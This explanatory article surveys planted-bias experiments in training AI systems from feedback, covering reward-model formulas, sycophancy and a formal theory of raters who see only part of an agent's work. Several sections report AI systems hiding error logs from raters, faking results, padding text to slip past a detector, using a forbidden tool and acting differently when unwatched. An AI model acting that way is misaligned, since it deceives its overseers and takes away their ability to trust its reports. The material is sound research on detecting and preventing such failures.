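# Planted-bias experiments: training AI systems on feedback with a known error

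## What a planted-bias experiment is

In a planted-bias experiment, researchers train an AI system on feedback that contains an error they know in advance. For instance, they may write a scoring program that gives full marks to any answer containing a certain word, or relabel a set of comparisons so that the more flattering answer always wins. Chatbots and many other AI systems learn part of their behaviour from judgements of their own outputs, and those judgements are sometimes wrong. Because the researchers know where the feedback is wrong, they can measure whether the system learns to exploit the error, how soon, and how the real quality of its outputs changes in the meantime.

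### Training from feedback

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs to do things nobody had written a scoring rule for. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and picked the better of each pair. The researchers trained a neural network on those choices to predict which clip a person would pick. A second network controlled the robot and learned by trial and error to produce clips that the first network scored highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

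The rater is the person, script or other AI model that supplies the feedback. The reward model is the network that predicts the rater's choices, and the policy is the system being trained.

Language models go through the same three steps, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. A rater reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that answer A beats answer B, given their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

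$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 per cent. Fitting uses the formula in reverse to estimate the scores from raters' choices. If raters choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted scores differ by about 1.

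In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this ruins the policy: Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and followable mathematical reasoning that ends in wildly wrong answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

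$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the new policy behaves exactly like the old one and grows quickly when the new policy favours text that was improbable under the old one. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

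The exact optimum for this problem multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the better-scoring answer ends up with 73 per cent of the probability when $\beta = 1$, and 98 per cent when the penalty is weaker, at $\beta = 0.25$.

Developers can skip some of these steps. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without retraining the policy. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For open-ended writing, they often replace it with an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs against instructions. Every version has the same weakness, because outputs that score well become more common whether or not they deserved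 the score.

### Why an ordinary training run cannot settle the cause

Suppose a chatbot learns in training to agree with users' false claims, which researchers call sycophancy. The raters may have knowingly preferred a wrong answer because it was supportive, or they may have shared the user's misconception and thought the answer was right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider both possibilities in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The comparison data look the same in either case, because the agreeing answer wins. The raters may also have judged well while the reward model learned the wrong pattern, for example because agreeing answers in the data also happened to be clearer. Each cause has a different remedy (new instructions, better-informed raters or a better reward model), so it matters which explanation is true. Shapira and colleagues call the existing evidence on sycophancy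 mostly observational, and Lambert treats it as an open research question which kinds of error produce the familiar failures.

Full access to the training records does not necessarily reveal what caused a model's behavior. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had started to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, gave only an early assessment that each change "may have played a part".

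*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles in runs of this sort. Nobody can observe the true quality of an output, so a rising score may mean improvement or exploitation. An AI judge has many biases at once, and they are hard to separate. Nobody knows at which step the exploitation began, either.

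Planting the error removes much of this difficulty. The experimenters can score every output with and without the error, and can train two policies that differ in only one respect. They also know from the start which behaviour to count. However, the experiment can't show how common the error is. A scripted rater that scores flattery too highly shows the effects of that bias, but only experiments with people can show whether people have it.

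### Quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues write the score that an output receives as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias term depends on a feature of the output that earns credit it should not, such as a favoured word or a flattering tone. The noise term is the remainder, which follows no pattern. For example, a careless click is as likely to help an answer as to hurt it.

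Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a theoretical paper without experiments, that noise fades as labels accumulate if the errors are independent of one another and centred on the right answer. Bias, an error that keeps pushing labels in the same direction, persists even if each rater works alone.

In 10,000 comparisons between answers of equal quality, where one answer in each pair is more flattering, raters who err only at random will choose the flattering answer about 5,000 times, give or take a hundred. Raters with a slight weakness for flattery might choose it 5,500 times. Collecting a million comparisons would measure that 55 per cent more precisely but would not move it towards 50. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 55 per cent into a score gap of 0.20. If training optimises the model hard against that gap, with $\beta = 0.05$, the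 ideal solution gives the flattering answer 98 per cent of the probability. Real training stops short of the ideal solution but shifts probability in the same direction.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, under light optimisation, agreement with false claims grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. To test this, they used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. With best-of-n sampling, the selected answers became more sycophantic on those prompts as n grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

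A consistent error does no harm if it treats all answers alike. If a rater scores every answer one point too high, the extra point cancels out when answers are compared. This probably explains why reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) stayed about as accurate when trained on ratings with a systematic shift as when trained on clean ratings. Random labels reduced accuracy, which on one benchmark fell from 80 per cent with a quarter of the labels randomised to 76 per cent with half of them randomised. A policy can exploit an error only if the error favours outputs that have some feature the policy can produce over outputs that lack it.

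Random error has its own limits. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the arithmetic for a checker that marks answers right or wrong. If it passes a share $\rho^+$ of the wrong answers and fails a share $\rho^-$ of the right ones, regardless of anything else about them, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

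With both rates at 20 per cent, $J$ is 0.6. Right answers still earn more, so the policy still learns to favour them, but more slowly. At $J = 0$ the policy has nothing to learn, and below zero training favours wrong answers. In one experiment from the survey, the model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent flipped, where the formula predicts just a delay. Random error tends to average out, but this depends on the model and the training set-up.

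*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of error. The researchers trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly. With a correct checker, both models went from about 20 per cent right to about 90. The researchers then introduced one type of error into the checker at a time. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left the final result largely intact. A checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" stopped progress early. Gupta and Joshi put the final accuracy at 64 per cent, against 86 in the run with a correct checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

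The outputs show why the results differed. The "Certainly" policy put the word in front of ordinary, mostly correct working. The "python" policy learned to write program code along with the word, and then to invent the number that the code would have printed. The results depended on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared at the start and whether it accompanied right or wrong answers.

The error rate, by contrast, poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. In another variant, the checker accepted near misses on either side of the true answer. Accepting them on only one side made the checker more accurate at the start of training but produced a worse policy. Not every systematic error did lasting damage. When the checker rejected all correct answers written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and caught up.

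### Four places to plant an error

An experimenter can easily plant an error in the rater, either by hiding part of the scene from a person or by replacing the person with a script that follows a faulty rule. Casper and colleagues describe a case where such an error arose by accident. People judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked like grasping, instead of reaching for it. Christiano and colleagues used a script with no errors, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, as a benchmark for their human raters. Changing one line would make such a script biased. An error in the rater passes through the entire training loop, so the experiment tests all of it at once.

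The experimenter can also plant the bias in the preference data, by changing or adding labels in an existing set of comparisons so that a chosen feature wins more often than it should. Casper and colleagues describe how a hostile annotator might do this by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. The experimenter can use the method to measure how many bad labels it takes for the reward model to learn to favour the feature. The reward model may not learn the bias, in which case it never reaches the policy.

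Experimenters can also skip the raters and alter the score itself, as Egashira and colleagues did with their checker. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to an AI judge's score whenever an output shows a chosen feature. This method gives exact control over the size of the error, but it doesn't show whether a reward model would have learned the same error from comparisons. Such errors also occur without being planted. Gupta and Joshi report a run with an AI judge that was prone to approve stock openings, in which 94 per cent of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:".

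Finally, an experimenter can leave every score alone and instead teach the model a claim about its grader. This is done with synthetic document fine-tuning, further training on invented articles and papers that present the claim as fact, for example that reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them. In the other designs, a policy can find the error by chance and repeat the behaviour because it was rewarded. This design tests whether a model acts on the claim when no reward has ever reinforced the behaviour.

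### What every study has to report

Exploitation means the behaviour favoured by the planted bias becomes more frequent during training without a matching gain in quality. To show this, a study has to report the clean reward, how often the favoured behaviour occurs, and the result of a run without the bias.

The clean reward is the score that the same output would get without the planted bias. Researchers compare it with the proxy reward, the score used to train the policy. In arithmetic, the clean reward measures whether the answer is correct. In open-ended tasks, it comes from either a gold judge (a strong model or known reward function that the experiment treats as the truth) or an ordinary AI judge without the added bonus. Wang and colleagues use an ordinary judge and describe their clean score as an operational reference for quality. That caution is appropriate, since the judge still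 has any biases it had before the experiment.

Counting the behaviour links a gap between the two rewards to a specific cause. It also lets researchers identify the onset, the training step at which exploitation first becomes measurable. Wang and colleagues date the onset only when the gap between proxy and clean reward and the share of high-scoring outputs that show the planted feature have each passed a threshold. The count's accuracy depends on the detector. When Egashira and colleagues penalised English, their second model, OLMo3-7B, evaded the language-detection software by padding its answers with repetitive English words. Anyone relying on the automatic counts alone would have concluded that it had stopped writing English.

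The run without the bias is the easiest of the three to leave out, because researchers can compare the biased run with the model before training instead. That comparison can mislead in both directions. Scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites work in which purely random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark, through a quirk of the training algorithm. A score can also rise even though the bias is holding it down. Wang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a judge that gave extra credit for certain words, and its score on a health benchmark rose from 42.8 to 44.4, but the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

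## Theory of a rater who sees only part of the task

An honest, careful rater can still give biased feedback if they can't see part of the work. Someone who approves a coding assistant's work usually reads a summary or a log, and rarely every command behind it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically how training on such a rater's feedback affects a policy. The planted bias in their study is a belief that assigns fixed odds to what happened behind any given log. The tasks are tiny, so they could calculate the clean reward and the proxy reward of every policy exactly.

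### What training maximises

A policy carries out a task and produces a history $s$, the full sequence of states that the computer passed through. The history has a true value $G(s)$, the total reward it would earn from a rater who saw everything. The actual rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and several histories can leave the same log. The rater's belief $B(s' \mid o)$ gives a probability to each history $s'$ that might lie behind the log $o$. The rater values a log at the average over those histories, so the apparent value of a history is

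$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

Suppose a history worth 10 and a history worth 0 leave the same log, and the rater thinks the first is 70 per cent likely. Both then have an apparent value of 7.

The rater compares logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values as the scores. A developer who overlooks the hidden part of the task fits a reward model to these choices as if the rater had seen the full histories. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted scores equal the apparent values, up to a constant that makes no difference. Training therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average apparent value of what the policy $\pi$ does, but the developer wanted to maximise $J(\pi)$, the average true value. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

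This derivation assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given history always produces the same log. If chance also affected what the rater saw, the choice frequencies would be averages over several logs, and the formula would no longer recover the right scores from them.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistake about a history with two quantities, the overestimation error $E^+$ and the underestimation error $E^-$:

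$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over the histories that a policy produces. The researchers then compare the learned policy with the one that has the highest true value.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. Overjustification means sacrificing too much to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor and spends all of it documenting last week's work. The supervisor is well informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

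Neither definition requires intent. The researchers borrow a definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can meet this definition without modeling what the rater thinks.

The main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic and that the truly best policy does not also look best. Under these conditions, a learned policy that is optimal for appearances but not for true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

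The proof is short. For any history, at least one of the two errors is zero, and their difference equals the apparent value minus the true value. Averaging over a policy's histories gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The learned policy looks better to the rater than the best policy but has a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals the rater's overestimation minus their underestimation, so the learned policy must lead to more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy with a lower true value is called overjustification.

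This result is only arithmetic and does not predict how large the damage will be. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it as an inequality in which the rater's net overestimate must grow by at least as much as the true value falls. The loss may be zero, because an overrated policy can still be the best one available. Training can also produce an underrated policy that is not the best one. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so training settles on a mediocre action that is better than it looks.

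### The software-installation example

In the main example, an AI agent installs graphics-card drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics cards. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 more for a working CUDA installation, and loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also add a standard command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. If it hides a failure this way, it loses a further $r$ points, because the rater dislikes concealment.

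If the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, either the agent stopped there or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The rater's suspicion, $p_H$, is the probability that the rater gives to the hidden failure. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these values for $r = 1$:

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, suspicion 0.5 | Apparent value, suspicion 0.9 |
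|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Installs, logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Installs, hides errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | **1.0** | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Installs, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | Installs, hides errors | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

Bold marks the best option in each column for each chance of success. When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent should try installing it and log any errors. A rater with suspicion 0.5 nevertheless rewards hiding the errors and overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average, a case of deceptive inflation.

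The tipping point depends only on what happens after a failure. A logged failure costs the agent 5 points. A hidden one costs it $p_H(5+r)$ points in the rater's eyes, because the rater suspects it with probability $p_H$. Hiding therefore looks better as long as

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, so a rater has to be more than 83 per cent sure that something was concealed before honest logging scores higher. If the rater minds concealment more, with $r = 5$, the threshold falls to one half. The threshold does not depend on the chance of success.

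The 5 in the formula is the penalty for trying and failing, compared with not trying. If the rater marked an honest failure no lower than no attempt, the threshold would fall to zero, and even the slightest suspicion would make honest logging the better choice. So the incentive to hide errors comes partly from how harshly the rater penalises visible ones.

When CUDA installs only 10 per cent of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion in the rater leads it to do so. A rater with little suspicion rewards hidden attempts. A very suspicious rater mistakes the silence after an honest stop for a cover-up, so the agent does better by making a logged attempt that will probably fail. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to show that it has nothing to hide.

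In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. Here the normal settings log only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as not trying. The agent can switch on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the rater dislikes the clutter, at a cost of $r$. The rater's trust, $p_D$, is the probability that silence means success. If the installation succeeds with probability $p$, training switches between two wrong policies at

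$$p_D = \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the threshold is 0.3. Below it, the agent installs NumPy with detailed logging, while above it the agent skips the installation and takes credit for it anyway. The agent never chooses the truly best policy, a quiet installation, because doing nothing produces the same log as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible failure.

In this example, at a trust of 0.9, the agent that skips NumPy counts as showing overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, because its true value is lower and the rater no longer underestimates it. The formal definition of overjustification is awkwardly broad, since it covers any inferior policy that the rater underestimates less, even one that provides no extra information, as here.

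### Tests with a synthetic rater

Lang and colleagues also ran the training on both examples, using a synthetic rater with a chosen level of suspicion or trust. Their reward model had one adjustable number for each state. They fitted it to the rater's exact choice probabilities for every pair of histories, then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. The experiment had no sampling error and no neural network, so it mainly tests the algebra and gives little evidence about how a language model would behave.

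They set the chance of success at 50 per cent and varied the rater's belief and the penalty $r$. In the CUDA task, the learned policy changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, it matched the theory except in four settings, where the agent installed NumPy with detailed logging although the theory predicted it would skip the installation.

The form of the reward model probably explains the exceptions. The model attaches a single reward to the "stopped" state, wherever the agent stops, but the trusting rater gives credit for silence after a Python installation and not for an empty log. The fitted reward is a compromise between the two, which makes skipping NumPy look somewhat worse than the theory assumes. The conflict doesn't arise in the CUDA task, because there the rater is equally suspicious of both kinds of silence.

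The researchers then tried a remedy. They gave the learning system the rater's exact belief, so that it could interpret each choice as a judgement about what the rater thought had happened. They compared this with ordinary training in four settings, all with $r = 1$:

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about silence | Ordinary training | Training with the belief known | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
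| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Detailed logging | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Ordinary training failed in all four settings, and the remedy found the true optimum in three. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy successes. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the feedback in that task is not enough to determine the right policy.

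### Why knowing the belief may not be enough

A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore depend only on the average value of the two possible histories, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely and values each success at 10. A second rater with the same beliefs might value success with hidden errors at 110 and success with honest logging at −90. The average would still be 10, so both raters would make the same choices. A learning system that learned the second rater's values would produce an agent that always hides errors, and more feedback of this kind would not correct it.

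The researchers call the set of such undetectable changes the ambiguity. If $\mathbf{B}$ is the table of the rater's beliefs and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ is the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states into the value of a history, the ambiguity is

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The set $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the values of histories that averages to zero for each log under the rater's beliefs. The set $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains the values that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If the two sets share only the zero change, unlimited feedback from a rater with known beliefs determines the true values up to a constant.

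The NumPy task has no ambiguity, even though it also contains two histories with the same log, because other logs supply the missing information. Comparing the rater's judgements of a visible NumPy failure with and without Python installed gives the value of Python. That determines the value of stopping after Python, which can be combined with the known belief to determine the value of a quiet success.

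The paper proves that when ambiguity remains, some reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than ordinary training does. It also proves that a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related source of error, in which the learning system computes beliefs from an approximate model of the environment and so attaches slightly wrong features to each comparison.

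*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to more realistic beliefs. It describes a rater as judging how strongly certain features are present, because nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. In one example, the rater evaluates four blocks of code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but misses a security hole in one block. The feedback then contains no information about how much the rater dislikes security holes, so a reward function that favours them fits the feedback as well as the true one.

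Adding a fifth block with a hole that the rater does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the rater still misses the first hole. This works only if the learning system knows which holes the rater saw. Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model of the rater can suffice if it can express the rater's true values and beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model but have not tested this.

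### How much depends on the assumptions

The theory relies on the assumption that the rater's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average, and the problem would disappear. In the CUDA task, such a rater's suspicion would be 1 for an agent that always hides its errors and 0 for an agent that always stops after the drivers. A rater with a fixed level of suspicion must be wrong about at least one of them.

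Real raters fall somewhere in between. A person who discovers one hidden error will probably read the next silent log differently, and in the 50 per cent case a rise in suspicion from 0.5 to 0.9 is enough to make honest logging score higher. But a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons reflects the raters' earlier level of suspicion until someone collects new ones. A scripted rater's belief is fixed, so an experiment that uses one cannot measure how quickly people learn to suspect hidden errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) assumes a more active human, who works alongside the AI system and can respond to everything seen and done so far.

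The choice rule is also idealised, since people do not calculate expected values and then choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to do no better. They support this with an example in which no choice rule leads training to select the best action. An agent has three actions, and the rater cannot tell the results of the second and third apart. The third is the best, but it occasionally produces the first action's result instead. If the rater prefers the result that the second and third appear to share, training selects the second, which always produces it. If the rater prefers the first action's result, training selects the first.

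Two further simplifications affect how far the theory applies to chatbots. First, it assumes that the rater's view depends only on the state of the environment, so the agent can suppress a log entry but cannot describe its own work in words. A chatbot that can do this has many more ways to create a false impression. Second, it assumes that the rater knows what each outcome is worth and is uncertain only about which one occurred. *RLHS* (2025) deals with a different mistake, in which users see the whole conversation but mispredict how acting on the chatbot's advice will turn out.

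Experiments with language models only partly fit the theory. Li and colleagues trained three small models to answer search questions, scored only the final answers, and gave the models access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Use of the tool rose from under 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent in all three. In a role-playing task where the models could conceal their own mistakes or motives, deception was already common before training, and in one model it fell by more than half. Li and colleagues did not specify or measure what a rater believed about the hidden steps, so their experiments cannot test the thresholds. They also object that a researcher must specify such beliefs by hand for each task, which is impractical for open-ended work. They instead train a second model to search the full record for deception, and penalise the first model when a separate checker confirms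 the second model's findings.

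## Scripted and limited-view raters in early reinforcement learning

Researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs with scripted raters for years before Lang and colleagues worked out their theory. The first scripts were error-free, later ones contained deliberate errors, and other experiments limited what the rater could see. Most of this work used small networks trained from scratch, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a language model would find an error. Researchers have since reused several of the designs with language models.

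### A script that reads the true reward

Christiano and colleagues needed to check whether learning from comparisons worked. They used eight simulated robot tasks that already had scoring rules, and hid the scores from the policy. An error-free script compared pairs of clips and picked the one with the higher hidden score. In separate runs, contractors made the comparisons instead. They read a description of the task, one or two sentences long, and spent three to five seconds on each comparison, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour.

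The original scoring rules also penalised large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints. The researchers deleted that penalty so that the script would not score something the contractors couldn't see in a video clip.

For each task, the researchers trained a policy on 700 human labels and compared it with policies trained on 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones. Policies trained on 700 scripted labels did nearly as well as those trained directly on the true score, and policies trained on 1,400 did slightly better than those trained on the true score. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient.

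Human feedback clearly beat scripted feedback on Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run to the right. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The scoring rule also included a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues think the human preference guided learning better. An ant that keeps falling over has to learn to stand before it can run, and the contractors' choices rewarded standing. In the driving game Enduro, a policy making random moves rarely overtakes another car. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their feedback outperformed one trained on the game's own score.

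In most of the other Atari games, human labels worked about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse. They often did about as well as a set of scripted labels 40 per cent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest the shortfall may be due to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, or an uneven pace of work that bunched the labels around a few stages of training.

These comparisons give only a rough measure of human error. On Ant, the contractors and the script followed different rules. Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results on the robot tasks are averages of five runs. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the eight robot tasks.

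Even when the script judged every clip correctly, the resulting policy sometimes behaved badly. In one variation, the researchers collected all the scripted labels at the start of training, and a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true score from the early clips. Collecting new labels throughout training helped to prevent this. Such failures are another reason for a planted-bias experiment to include a run without the bias.

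### Scripts that make mistakes

A perfect script is an unrealistic stand-in for a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of scripted teachers with one adjustable flaw each, and tested learning algorithms on simulated walking robots and robot arms. The basic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula with two added settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_i - V_j)}} \qquad V_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i$$

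Here $r_t^i$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$, and $H$ is the number of steps in the clip. The constant $\beta$ sets how consistently the teacher picks the clip with the higher value. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks at random, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ it always picks that clip.

The short-sighted teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$, so each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about two-thirds of the weight. The mistaken teacher gives the opposite of the right answer 10 per cent of the time. The skipping teacher skips a comparison if neither clip contains much reward. The indifferent teacher calls a tie when the two totals are close. The threshold for both the skipping and indifferent teachers is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length, so it rises as the policy improves.

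Wrong labels often led to poor performance. Skipped comparisons and ties did little harm, and on Quadruped, a difficult walking task, they led to better policies than perfect labels did. Lee and colleagues present most of these results as graphs, but *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for the same teachers, with the error rate of the teacher that makes mistakes raised to 30 per cent. The table shows its results for PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from comparisons, with scores out of 1,000 for the walking tasks and the percentage of successful attempts for the arm tasks.

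| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Indifferent | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Mistaken (30% wrong) | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The differences among the first four rows are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. On Hammer, the success rate with a perfect teacher had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. The drop in the last row is much larger, even though Cheng and colleagues allowed two to four times as many labels at that error rate.

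The mistaken teacher's errors are random, so more labels should compensate for them, and they did. Cheng and colleagues developed a training method that discards labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that conflict most. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, doubling the number of labels raised this method's score on Walker from 493 to 741, and its success rate on Button Press from 39 to 80 per cent. The method would probably be much less useful against a consistent bias, because a reward model can learn such a bias as easily as any other pattern, and the biased labels would then match its predictions.

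The short-sighted teacher consistently favours clips that end well. The policy cannot exploit this bias by saving its good behaviour for the end of a clip, because B-Pref cuts clips from arbitrary points in the policy's experience. The bias does change some labels, but a robot that is walking well at the end of a short clip was probably also walking well at the beginning.

B-Pref therefore tests robustness, measuring how much true reward a policy still earns when its teacher is unreliable. It does not test exploitation, because it does not count any behaviour that the errors favour. A learning method might cope well with random mistakes and still pick up every consistent bias in its feedback. B-Pref is also limited because, as Cheng and colleagues warn, scripted mistakes may not resemble human ones.

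### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

In the best-known early case of exploitation, a simulated robot hand moved in front of an object and so only appeared to human raters to grasp it. OpenAI described the case in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of its work with Christiano and colleagues. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

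The researchers had not planted this limited view; they discovered it from the robot's behaviour. The announcement gives no figures for how often the trick worked or when in training it appeared. The robot could learn the trick without a model of what people could see, by trying many positions and repeating the ones they preferred. The remedy changed the picture the raters saw, without changing the raters or their instructions.

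### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) deliberately limits what a supervisor sees. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the absent-supervisor version, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The short route crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. If so, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the forbidden square. Otherwise, there is no penalty.

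The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that always deducts the 30 points. This is the clean reward, and the score the agent sees is the proxy reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives worked values for the same task. The long route takes nine steps and earns 41 points on either score. The short route earns 47 when nobody is watching, but its clean reward is only 17. Averaged over watched and unwatched episodes, the possible strategies compare as follows:

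| Strategy | Proxy reward | Clean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Take the short route only when unwatched | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |

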